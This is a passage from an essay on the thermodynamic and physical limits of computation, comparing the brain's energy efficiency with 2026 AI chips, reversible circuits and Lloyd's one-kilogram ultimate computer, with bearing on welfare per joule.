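gap = P / (R × b × kT ln 2)

Here P is the power counted, R is the number of operations per second, and b is the number of bits each operation erases. Sharma compares FLOPs directly with bit erasures, which in effect sets b to 1, and warns that the comparison is only qualitative. With Sharma's middle value for R and the same body temperature for both, the inputs compare as follows.

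| Input | Sharma | Ma and Guo | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power counted (watts) | 20 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Operations per second | 10^16 | 6.24 × 10^18 | 624 |
| Bits erased per operation | 1 | 128 | 128 |
| Gap between brain and limit | 670,000 | 1.26 | 530,000 |

The largest factor is the number of operations, and Ma and Guo's figure for it is the hardest to accept. They model the brain as small spheres of neurons that store information in repeating patterns of spikes. The number of patterns a sphere can store depends on how finely it can distinguish the timing of spikes. Their headline estimate uses the finest resolution physics allows, the Planck time of 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. Nothing in a neuron operates on that scale, and they suggest that the true resolution may be between 10^-18 and 10^-12 seconds.

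This gives the brain a memory of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. Ma and Guo then assume that the brain goes through this entire memory every 50 milliseconds and that each operation involves three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and one output:

(7.48 × 10^18 × 8) / (3 × 64 × 0.05) ≈ 6.2 × 10^18 operations per second

Their more conservative memory estimate, which connects the spheres in a simpler way, is 8.24 × 10^15 bytes. The same formula then gives about 7 × 10^15 operations per second, and the gap grows from 1.26 to more than 1,000, although this estimate still uses the Planck time.

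They also calculate the brain's speed from its spikes. If 86 billion neurons each fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second and perform 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, the total is between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Those firing rates are the fastest a neuron can physically manage. At the ten spikes a second that Tkachenko calls typical, the low end drops to 8.6 × 10^14. Even at 128 bits per operation and counting only 3 watts, the brain would then use about 9,000 times the Landauer minimum energy.

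The second factor, the number of bits per operation, is based more on convention than on evidence. Ma and Guo assume that each operation erases two 64-bit numbers because scientific supercomputers use 64-bit arithmetic. Noisy synapses hardly need such precision, but one bit is probably too few, since a synaptic event that changes a neuron's voltage is more than a yes or no. Using about 10 bits would reduce Sharma's middle figure to about 70,000.

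The third factor is which part of the brain's power use to count. Ma and Guo count about 3 watts for computing and communication, leaving out about 9 watts that they assign to keeping the brain warm and 3 to 8 watts for other processes. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, argue that figures in bits per joule mean little unless researchers state which energy flows they include. A fair comparison with the limit must also include the energy used to prepare any fresh memory, since blank memory stores negentropy. For welfare per joule, the right figure is the full 20 watts, because a brain without upkeep soon stops feeling anything. One could also defend using the body's 100 watts.

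*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) proposes that single protons moving inside ion channels, the gates in a neuron's membrane, each perform one logical operation at the Landauer limit.

That gives more than 1.2 × 10^21 operations per second, which would take about 3.6 watts at the limit. But the proposal assumes perfect efficiency, so it isn't evidence of that efficiency. *Brain activity and cognition* summarises experiments by Simon Laughlin and colleagues, who found that visual cells in blowflies use about 5 × 10^-14 joules for each bit of information they process, about 17 million times the limit. This figure counts only useful information, and a cell may erase many bits internally for each one it passes on.

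Jake Cannell, whose claims about the brain's efficiency prompted the forum thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, argues for a smaller gap by treating communication as a kind of computing. He divides any computer into tiles, so that a wire is a row of tiles that each copy a bit to the next. An ordinary wire dissipates energy at every tile, and he adds that fast, reliable operation takes several times the Landauer limit per bit. If he is right, much of the energy the brain uses for communication is unavoidable for a machine of its size and layout. His argument is about what is practical for such a machine, and he accepts that fully reversible computers are possible in theory, though they would be much larger and slower.

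### AI accelerators in 2026

AI accelerators are chips built to perform many simple multiplications and additions at once. According to NVIDIA's specifications, compiled by Sharma, its 2026 accelerator, Rubin, performs about 5 × 10^16 FLOP per second at roughly 2,000 watts, or 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. This is a peak figure for operations on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

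Under the Landauer limit, at most 7 × 10^23 bits per second can be erased with 2,000 watts at 300 kelvin. If each FLOP erases its two 4-bit inputs, Rubin erases 4 × 10^17 bits per second, so it uses about 1.7 million times the minimum energy. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second and erases 8 bits in each, it uses about 84,000 times the minimum. On these assumptions, the brain is about 20 times as efficient as the chip.

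Chips rarely reach their peak performance because they spend time and energy moving data. Sharma takes 10^12 FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for 2026, which makes the brain about 500 times as efficient as a chip. Cooling and other overheads in data centres add 20 to 50 per cent to the electricity used for computing.

Chips, like brains, use most of their energy on communication. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), but fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much, according to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. The addition alone uses about 200,000 times the Landauer limit for 32 bits. Yanagida and colleagues put a single bit operation in ordinary chip logic at about 10^-15 joules, five to six orders of magnitude above the limit.

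Language models show a similar gap in energy per token (a word or piece of a word). In the current version of *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025), Tkachenko estimates that a model with 65 billion parameters uses about 1 joule per token on present hardware. The Landauer limit for the same calculation in 16-bit arithmetic is about 10^-8 joules, or about 10^8 times less.

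### How much further chips can improve

Rubin is some evidence that gains per chip are slowing, because its peak efficiency on 4-bit numbers is lower than that of its predecessor, Blackwell. Blackwell draws about 1,000 watts and peaks at about 4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Sharma explains that Rubin's gains appear at the level of whole racks. Rubin's memory moves about 22 terabytes per second, against 8 for Blackwell, so the chips waste less energy waiting for data and moving it.

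Some of the earlier gains in efficiency came from using fewer bits per number, and there is little room left to continue. El Capitan, a supercomputer for scientific work, achieves 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule on 64-bit numbers. According to Sharma, each halving of the number of bits makes a FLOP two to four times as efficient, so the four halvings from 64 bits to 4 bits make it 16 to 256 times as efficient. Only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 1.

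Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, reports that Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years, is also slowing, based on data on processors from 1975 to 2025. Transistor counts are only indirect evidence about energy, and Koomey still sees room for improvement from better software, better chip design and smaller switches.

In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the maximum energy efficiency of conventional transistor chips. They added up the least energy a chip needs to switch its transistors, charge its wires and make up for leaking current. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time and about 190 times Rubin's peak. Such a chip would still use more than 9,000 times the Landauer minimum. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about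 future transistors and wires, but it suggests that conventional chips will stop becoming more efficient long before they reach the Landauer limit.

Other kinds of hardware may use even less energy. Tkachenko analyses a network built like a set of springs, in which the input pulls on the first layer and the other layers settle into positions determined by the network's weights. Each input has only one resting state, so the network stores no bit that it must later erase. If the input changes slowly enough, settling dissipates no energy. He estimates that at the fastest useful speed the network would dissipate about 10^-14 joules per token, around a millionth of the Landauer benchmark for digital arithmetic.

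He tested the theory only in simulations of a tiny network that recognised handwritten digits, and accuracy collapsed when the work fell below the level of thermal noise. The estimate leaves out the energy for storing weights, converting signals and correcting errors, and the theory does not cover attention, the central operation in present language models. The theory does show that the Landauer limit applies to memory rather than to arithmetic itself. The limit may likewise not apply when dendrites add up electrical currents, since they do not store each input as a bit.

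### How many brains a joule could run

A brain-second is the computing that a human brain does in one second. The brain uses 20 joules in that time, so it gets 0.05 brain-seconds per joule. The number a machine could get per joule depends on how many FLOP a brain-second takes and how many bits each FLOP erases. The three cases below combine values from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP per second with 1, 10 or 100 bits per FLOP. Together they span Tkachenko's range of 10^15 to 10^19 bits per second.

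| Headroom | FLOP per brain-second | Bits erased per FLOP | Brain-seconds per joule, 2026 chips | Brain-seconds per joule, best conventional chips | Brain-seconds per joule, Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^17 | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 35 |
| Middle | 10^16 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 3,500 |
| High | 10^15 | 1 | 0.001 | 4.7 | 350,000 |

The column for 2026 chips uses Sharma's realistic figure of 10^12 FLOP per joule, and the next column uses the 2023 ceiling. That ceiling assumes 4-bit arithmetic is precise enough, so its low value is optimistic. On these figures, present chips are 50 to 5,000 times less efficient than a brain. The best possible conventional chips would range from no more efficient than a brain to about 90 times more efficient.

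A machine at the Landauer limit would be 700, 70,000 or 7 million times as efficient as a living brain. In the middle case, it would need about 0.3 milliwatts to run a brain. Tkachenko calculates that a square millimetre of ground on Earth receives enough sunlight to supply this power.

Very reliable conventional memory cells release about 45 times the minimum heat, which would reduce all three gains and cut the low case from 700 to about 16. Colder surroundings would raise all three, by a factor of about 100 in deep space today. If most of the brain's work were reversible and it erased only Tkachenko's lower bound of 10^12 bits per second, the gain would be in the billions.

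Even Ma and Guo's figures imply only about 8 × 10^20 erasures per brain-second, which would take 2.3 watts at room temperature. A machine at the Landauer limit would therefore be about nine times as efficient as a 20-watt brain. If it had the same experiences as a person, it would get about nine times as much welfare from each joule. In the middle case it would get 70,000 times as much, with experiences no more intense than a human's. Super-beneficiaries are therefore physically possible on most of these assumptions, provided that computational functionalism is true.

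## Reversible circuits that avoid the cost of erasure

A reversible computer uses only steps it can undo, so the Landauer limit does not apply to it. In principle it could run a mind on far less than the 0.3 milliwatts that a brain's computation might need at the limit. Engineers have built experimental processors along these lines, but none uses anywhere near so little energy. Reversible circuits still lose energy to electrical resistance, leaking current and random errors, and the usual way to reduce the loss from resistance is to compute more slowly.

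### Gates that lose no information

A gate is logically reversible if its outputs always determine its inputs. The AND gate is irreversible because three different inputs give the output 0. The Toffoli gate is a reversible gate that takes three bits, A, B and C, returns A and B unchanged, and flips C only when A and B are both 1.

| A, B | AND | Toffoli output if C = 0 | Toffoli output if C = 1 |
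|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

If C starts as 0, the third output is A AND B, so the Toffoli gate can act as an AND gate. But each of its eight possible inputs gives a different output, and applying the gate twice restores the original bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) defines a gate's energy cost as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. AND has four inputs and two outputs, so its energy cost is one bit. The Toffoli gate has eight of each, so its energy cost is zero. A circuit of Toffoli gates can compute anything that a circuit of ordinary gates can, with only a constant factor more gates.

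Reversible circuits need extra memory. Each Toffoli gate that replaces an AND gate writes its answer to a blank bit and keeps the inputs A and B, so leftover bits accumulate over a long computation.

### Computing, copying and uncomputing

Landauer concluded in the 1960s that reversible computing was a dead end, because a record of every step would soon fill the memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes the solution that Landauer's IBM colleague Charles Bennett published in 1973. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the program backwards, which clears the record without erasing it.

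Suppose a circuit has to check whether four bits, A, B, C and D, are all 1. It has three blank scratch bits and one blank output bit.

1. Compute: three Toffoli gates set the scratch bits to s1 = A AND B, s2 = C AND D, and s3 = s1 AND s2.
2. Copy: another reversible gate flips the output bit if s3 is 1.
3. Uncompute: the three Toffoli gates run again in the opposite order. The first flips s3 back to 0 if it was 1, because s1 and s2 still hold the values that produced it. The other two then clear s2 and s1 in the same way.

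The circuit ends with its inputs, its answer and three blank scratch bits. It has used seven gates instead of three and erased nothing.

The method works because the scratch bits are not random. A and B determine s1, so s1 adds nothing to the entropy of the whole memory. Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, attribute the Landauer energy loss in computing to the loss of correlations between bits. A circuit that resets s1 without using A and B loses the correlation between s1 and those inputs and wastes energy, as does a circuit that separately erases two bits that always match. Operations that preserve the correlation can use arbitrarily little energy.

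If each step leaves one bit behind, a program of a million steps needs a million bits of scratch memory before it can start to run backwards. Bennett later found ways to use less memory by taking more steps. A simple one divides the program into 100 stretches of 10,000 steps. After each stretch, the computer saves a copy of its working state and uncomputes that stretch's record. When it has the answer, it recomputes the stretches from last to first to cancel the saved copies. With a working state of 100 bits, this takes about 20,000 bits of extra memory instead of a million, but about four million steps instead of two million.

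Demaine and colleagues consider the general methods for making any program reversible impractical because they need up to quadratically more memory or exponentially more time. They also note that in a computer with limited memory, using more of it only delays the erasure. One standard method of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network needs about 1,000 times as much memory for 1,000 points if it erases nothing. Some programs do much better. For example, another method of finding these routes, which is only partly reversible, erases about a thousandth as many bits as its ordinary version and takes about the same time and memory. A computer may therefore get most of the benefit without being fully reversible.

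### Why slower switching wastes less heat

An ordinary chip would waste energy even if its logic lost no information. To store a 1, it charges a capacitor of capacitance C by suddenly connecting it to a supply at a fixed voltage V. The supply delivers an energy of CV². Half of this becomes heat in the connecting wires and transistors, and the other half is stored on the capacitor and becomes heat when the chip later drains the capacitor.

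Adiabatic switching instead raises the supply voltage gradually, so that it is never much higher than the voltage on the capacitor. If the charge CV flows over a time t, the current is CV/t. A resistance R then produces

heat = (CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t)

Doubling the charging time t halves the heat. When t is 20 times RC, the heat is CV²/20, a tenth of the loss from sudden charging. The supply recovers the energy on the capacitor by lowering its voltage just as gradually, so that the charge flows back. A resonator, a circuit in which energy oscillates as in a pendulum, then stores the energy for the next step.

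The power supply can recover the charge only if the circuit still records which capacitors are charged, so adiabatic switching works best with reversible logic. If a circuit has already overwritten its inputs, the charge has no controlled path back to the supply.

*RENESIS* (2026), which presents a method for converting ordinary circuits into adiabatic ones, describes the exchange of energy for time as essentially one for one. It warns that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit means little without the circuit's speed, because slowing any such circuit lowers the figure. Most adiabatic designs also carry every signal on two wires. The power supply has to generate several overlapping voltage waves, and an inefficient supply can lose all the energy that the logic saves.

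### Results from hardware and simulations

In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) built a ring of 256 Josephson junctions, devices in which a thin barrier separates two superconductors, and cooled it to 4.2 kelvin. Each bit was a small vortex of current that carried one quantum of magnetic flux, and a steady current pushed the vortices around the ring. At up to about 1.4 billion laps per second, each vortex dissipated less than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 for every junction it passed.

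This doesn't contradict Landauer's argument, because the ring moves bits without erasing any. The figure is also per junction, and at the top of that speed range a full lap dissipated about 256 times the limit. The limit is lower at 4.2 kelvin, but refrigeration would cancel out that advantage.

The team also built a ring that included nSQUIDs, pairs of junctions intended as components for reversible logic. This ring dissipated at least 16 times the limit per shift, probably because the vortices met energy barriers where the nSQUID sections joined the ordinary ones. Both rings only moved bits, and neither performed the logic that computing also requires.

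*Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) reports simulations of superconducting circuits for the NAND gate, which returns the opposite of AND and is enough to build any logic circuit. The circuit's two-bit state behaves like a ball in a landscape with four valleys, one for each pair of values. In one design, the circuit resets the first bit to 0 only if the second bit is 0. A ball that starts in the valley for (1, 0) rolls down into the valley for (0, 0), and the energy of its fall becomes heat.

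Averaged over the four inputs, this operation took 53.6 kT of work in the simulated circuit, about 150 times the minimum. The minimum is 0.347 kT because the operation loses half a bit on average. In the team's other design, the ball's momentum also carries it from one valley to another when the second bit is 1, which flips the first bit without losing information. That design was faster and made fewer errors without using more energy. Both designs still erase information for half of their inputs, so neither is fully reversible.

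Silicon circuits are further from the limit but closer to commercial use. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built reversible test chips in the 1990s, including general-purpose processors. Demaine and colleagues report that an adiabatic clock circuit cut the energy use of some AMD processors from 2012 by 24 per cent. The London company Vaire Computing has since combined reversible logic with a resonator on a single test chip, Ice River. In August 2025 the chip used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

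Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines a recovery factor, R_f, as the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost in each cycle, so a chip recovers a share 1 − 1/R_f of the energy its logic uses. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1 and recovers nothing. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives Ice River's factors at 500 million cycles per second as 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors. These correspond to savings of 29 and 44 per cent, and the figure for the adder agrees with the one in Science News. Both factors come from Vaire through the press, and Vaire's paper contains no measurements of the chip.

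The company had expected a factor of 2, based on its simulations. Co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic on this chip simple and planned to concentrate on logic in its next one.

A 30 per cent saving would still leave NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator using more than a million times the Landauer minimum. In *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) simulated adiabatic gates in a more advanced silicon process. Single gates used up to 3.83 times less energy than ordinary ones, and an adder up to 5.3 times less. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026), a related simulation study, found a similar advantage of about fivefold, but only at reduced speeds.

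In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) modelled circuits that would recycle about 29/30 of their energy in each cycle (a recovery factor of 30), but even that would close little of the gap.

### Leakage, errors and the contents of memory

Transistors let a little current through even when they are off, and a slower step gives them more time to do so. The energy lost in a step of duration t is therefore roughly

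E = a/t + bt

where a/t is the loss to resistance and b is the power that leaks away. As with friction and errors in a mind that lives on a fixed stock of negentropy, the sum is smallest, at 2√(ab), when t = √(a/b).

Suppose, for illustration, that a gate loses 10^-16 joules to resistance when a step takes one nanosecond, and that it leaks 10^-11 watts. Suppose also that a brain-second takes 10^17 steps, one for each bit that an ordinary computer would erase in the middle estimate of the brain's computation. This count is optimistic, since uncomputing alone would at least double it.

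| Time per step (nanoseconds) | Resistance (joules) | Leakage (joules) | Total per step (joules) | Joules per brain-second | Gates needed to run a brain in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-16 | 10^-20 | 1.0 × 10^-16 | 10 | 10^8 |
| 10 | 10^-17 | 10^-19 | 1.0 × 10^-17 | 1 | 10^9 |
| 100 | 10^-18 | 10^-18 | 2.0 × 10^-18 | 0.2 | 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 10^-19 | 10^-17 | 1.0 × 10^-17 | 1 | 10^11 |

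Slowing each step from 1 to 10 nanoseconds cuts the energy per step almost exactly tenfold. Slowing to 100 nanoseconds cuts it only another fivefold, and slowing to 1,000 nanoseconds raises it. Leakage sets a minimum of 2 × 10^-18 joules per step, about 700 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. At that minimum the machine is 100 times as efficient as a brain, but a machine that erased every bit at the Landauer limit would be far more efficient.

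The floor falls only with the square root of the leakage, so gates that leaked a hundred times less would have a floor ten times lower and would reach it at a tenth of the speed. Lowering the floor to the Landauer limit would require cutting leakage by a factor of about half a million or reducing the resistance as well.

Error correction sets another floor on energy use. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley 2020) recounts Bennett's analysis of an imaginary computer made of perfectly hard, frictionless billiard balls. Turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would alter the pull of gravity enough to randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Any real computer therefore has to correct errors, which means discarding entropy. If one bit is erased every 300 million steps, as Reilly and Lloyd estimate, a brain-second of 10^17 steps would need about 3 × 10^8 erasures, or 10^-12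 joules at room temperature. That is far below the floor that leakage sets in the example.

A reversible computer must start with blank memory, which takes negentropy to prepare. Uncomputing restores most of this memory to its blank state, but the inputs and the answer remain. A mind that perceives the world constantly receives new inputs, which it must either store or erase.

Even a mind with no inputs changes from day to day, so its computer must keep or clear the old state. Suppose a brain emulation's state takes 10^15 bits. By saving checkpoints, a reversible computer could simulate a day, reversibly clear its scratch memory, and then erase only the state from the start of the day. An ordinary computer would erase about 9 × 10^21 bits in that day, roughly nine million times as many. The reversible computer would need about 6 × 10^18 bits of scratch memory, about 6,000 times the size of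 the state, and would run through the day twice forwards and twice backwards. Whether the extra runs would contain experience depends on the theory of consciousness.

### Welfare per joule and welfare per kilogram

The trade between energy and hardware has a simple form. Suppose a machine has N gates and each takes a time t per step. Ignoring leakage, it uses a power of P = Na/t² and completes N/t steps per second, which equals

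steps per second = √(NP/a)

Doubling either the power or the number of gates raises the rate of computation by 41 per cent, while doubling both doubles it. A machine with ten times as many gates can therefore do the same work on a tenth of the power. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its power to a quarter, so two slow chips do the work of one fast chip on half the power. Using many slow chips suits tasks that divide into parallel parts, as AI calculations do. A brain emulation probably divides well too, since neurons work in parallel, but on slow enough chips the mind would run slower than real time.

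Earley derives the same square root for large machines that must shed heat through their surface. An ordinary computer's heat grows with its rate of computation, so its top speed is proportional to its surface area A. A reversible computer can slow its gates to match the available cooling, and its top speed is proportional to √(AV), where V is its volume. Making a spherical computer 100 times wider would multiply an ordinary computer's speed by 10,000 and a reversible one's by 100,000. But the reversible machine would contain a million times as much matter, so each kilogram would compute at a tenth of its former rate.

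If a mind's experience depends only on its computation, running its reversible hardware ten times slower does not change any moment of that experience. Above the leakage floor, welfare per joule then rises tenfold and welfare per second per kilogram falls tenfold. Reversible hardware therefore loosens the limit on welfare per joule but not the limits per kilogram and per second, which come from how fast matter can change state. A civilisation short of energy would run its minds slowly on a lot of hardware, while one short of matter or time would run them fast and accept the extra heat.

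Knutsson's point that ratios of welfare per joule leave out what it takes to make the hardware matters more here, because a slower machine needs more hardware. The energy used to manufacture a gate, spread over its working life, adds a fixed power to b in the formula for E. Even a gate with no leakage would therefore have a most efficient speed, and running it below that speed would add more manufacturing energy per operation than it saved in heat.

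## Lloyd's one-kilogram computer: limits on speed and memory

Reversible hardware can reduce the energy a computation uses up, but a kilogram of matter can still perform only a limited number of steps per second. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He estimated the greatest speed and memory that physics would allow it, without proposing a way to build one. Each operation in his count is one logic operation on a few bits, such as flipping a 0 to a 1.

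### Energy and speed

The limit on speed comes from the Margolus-Levitin theorem. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least

t = πħ/2E

to reach a state that a measurement can always distinguish from the original. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the energy above the lowest level the system can have.

A single quantum bit shows why more energy allows faster change. Suppose it has two energy levels, 0 and 2E, and the state representing 0 is an equal superposition of both, giving it an average energy of E. Each level behaves like a wave that oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy, so the two levels drift out of step. After a time πħ/2E they are half a cycle apart, which puts the bit in the state representing 1. Lloyd notes that small quantum computers already flip bits at this speed for the energy they put into each flip.

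A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. One kilogram has an energy of mc², or 9.0 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This total does not depend on the computer's design. If the energy is spread evenly over a million gates, each gate runs a million times slower than a single gate with all the energy would.

Bremermann's limit, which Hans Bremermann proposed in 1962, is c²/h, or 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Because the Planck constant h equals 2πħ, Lloyd's rate of 2E/πħ equals 4E/h, exactly four times Bremermann's. Bremermann asked how much energy it takes to communicate a bit, and critics objected that he had misread Heisenberg's relation between energy and time. The relation gives the time that a state with a certain spread of energies needs to change into a different one, not the time needed to measure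 an energy. The Margolus-Levitin theorem gives a similar number without relying on the disputed step.

### Memory, temperature and the explosion

A system with W distinguishable states can store log2 W bits. Its maximum entropy is k ln W, so its memory in bits is that entropy divided by k ln 2. Lloyd estimated the greatest entropy that 9.0 × 10^16 joules can have inside one litre by treating the contents as light in thermal equilibrium. This light would have a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, almost 40 times that of the Sun's centre. Its entropy, 4E/3T, is 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Other kinds of particle would add a little, but even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the figure only tenfold.

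To reach this limit, the computer would have to turn all its matter into radiation. This would release energy equal to about 21 megatons of TNT, and the radiation would press on the walls at 300 trillion times atmospheric pressure. No known material could hold it, and it would escape the one-litre volume in less than a billionth of a second. No known process could convert ordinary matter so completely. Nuclear fusion converts less than 1 per cent of its fuel's mass into energy, and Lloyd has to appeal to black holes to justify ignoring the rule that protons and neutrons do not simply vanish.

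The working computer would look like an explosion to an outsider, and would differ from one only in its operator's control over it. The radiation in an explosion could be in any of its 2^(2.1 × 10^31) states, whereas the computer's radiation would be in one exactly known state at each step.

Errors would gradually destroy this control, and the computer could remove them only by radiating them from its surface. Lloyd calculates that it could radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits per second, so at full speed it could tolerate only about one error in ten billion operations. Radiating at that rate would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun, and the computer would have to replace all its energy every quarter of a nanosecond.

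Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit in each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei. The electrical forces between nuclei and electrons allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or 10^40 operations per second in total. By the Margolus-Levitin formula, that rate needs only about 1.7 million joules, less than half of what a kilogram of TNT releases.

Heat would still be a problem. If the computer had to erase one bit for every 300 million operations, as Reilly and Lloyd's estimate of error correction implies, it would give off about 100 gigawatts at room temperature. Slowing it to cut the heat to a kilowatt would leave 10^32 operations per second. At the middle estimate of 10^17 operations per brain-second, that is still enough for 10^15 brain-seconds of computing every second.

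### The black-hole version

A smaller computer can pass signals between its parts more quickly. In the one-litre version, each bit flips about ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the computer, so distant parts have to work almost independently. If the same kilogram shrank to a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, it would become a black hole. A signal could then travel around it in about the time one bit takes to flip.

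The black hole would have the same energy and therefore the same maximum speed, but it could store only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about five petabytes. Physicists have a precise value for this number because a black hole's entropy depends only on its surface area. To use the black hole as a computer, someone would have to encode the problem in the matter that formed it and read the answer from the Hawking radiation it emits as it evaporates. This would work only if the radiation preserves the information, which Lloyd treats as likely but unproven.

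A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds and perform at most 10^32 operations in that time. That is about 10^15 operations per joule of its mass, so a brain-second would take about 90 joules, compared with 20 in a living brain. The fastest possible one-kilogram computer could therefore support less experience per joule than a human brain, unless the radiation were captured and its energy reused.

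| Form of the kilogram | Operations per second | Memory (bits) | Operations per bit per second | Brain states of 10^15 bits it could store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^40 | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^10 |
| Radiation filling one litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 | 38 |

A brain emulation with 10^15 bits of state and 10^17 steps per second needs 100 operations per bit per second to run in real time. Real-time emulations would fill the memory of all three computers long before they reached the speed limits. The litre of radiation could hold 2 × 10^16 different minds, but it could compute 5 × 10^33 brain-seconds every second if each mind ran far faster than real time. The upper bound on welfare therefore changes by 17 orders of magnitude depending on whether a faster mind has more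 welfare per second of clock time.

### The Bekenstein bound

The Bekenstein bound limits the information I, in bits, in a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

A sphere with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres. With the energy of one kilogram, the bound is

2π × 0.062 × 9.0 × 10^16 / (3.16 × 10^-26 × 0.693) ≈ 1.6 × 10^42 bits

This is about 75 billion times Lloyd's figure. Storing information in long-wavelength light takes the least energy per bit, because each photon has little energy. But only a few distinct patterns of long-wavelength light fit in a small container, and adding more photons to the same patterns stores little extra information. To store a lot of information, the computer has to use shorter wavelengths, which take more energy per bit. At 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, the typical wavelength is about 2.5 × 10^-11 metres, billions of times smaller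 than the container.

As a result, the entropy of the radiation grows only as E^(3/4), while the bound grows in proportion to E. Only black holes reach the bound. Putting the radius of the one-kilogram black hole into the formula gives 3.8 × 10^16 bits, which is exactly its entropy. A black hole with a volume of one litre would store about 7 × 10^67 bits, but it would have the mass of seven Earths.

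Physicists disagreed for years about what the terms in the formula meant. Horacio Casini then proved a precise version, which limits how easily an observer confined to a region can distinguish its contents from empty space. Even empty space has entropy in quantum theory, so Casini subtracts that amount. The remainder can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as an amount of stored information. For this reason Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, describe the reading of the bound as a general limit on information as "folklore rather than established fact".

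They tested this interpretation on a theoretical communication channel. Alice, who can act anywhere in space, sends a message by creating one of several kinds of particle. Bob is accelerating, so he has access to only part of space and sees thermal radiation that obscures the message. The bound limited how many ordinary bits and quantum bits Bob could receive, but the number of zero-bits grew without limit as Alice used more kinds of particle. Zero-bits are a weaker resource that still allows tasks such as checking whether a quantum state matches a given one.

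When Hayden and Wang also restricted the space and energy available to Alice, the bound covered zero-bits too. A mind resembles this restricted case because it must both write and read its memories with the matter it has. The exception for zero-bits is therefore unlikely to let a brain or a computer remember more than the bound allows.

### Whether energy really limits speed

Lloyd's speed limit assumes that each logic operation takes the computer to a state fully distinguishable from the previous one. Jordan's theoretical system is a counterexample to the limit, because its individual steps do not reach such states. Michael Frank's *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* goes further than Lloyd and suggests that energy may simply be the speed at which a physical system computes.

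The counterexample's basic design needs roughly one extra quantum bit per step to keep track of its place in the computation, so a brain-second of 10^17 steps would need about 10^17 of them. Jordan shows how to cut this to about the square root of that number, but each interaction must then involve six quantum bits instead of four. If the forces between the bits have a fixed strength, the system uses less energy for a given speed but does not become arbitrarily fast. Nobody knows whether unlimited speed is possible without unlimited forces, or whether such a low-energy computer could work despite noise.

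Even in Jordan's system, two neighbouring bits cannot interact faster than light can travel between them. In a litre of ordinary matter with 10^25 nuclei, neighbours are about 5 × 10^-10 metres apart, so each could take part in at most about 6 × 10^17 operations per second. Removing the energy limit entirely would therefore raise the maximum speed to at most about 600 times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter. How to apply this reasoning near the density of a black hole is less clear, because bits there may not have definite locations.

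### The distance from present machines

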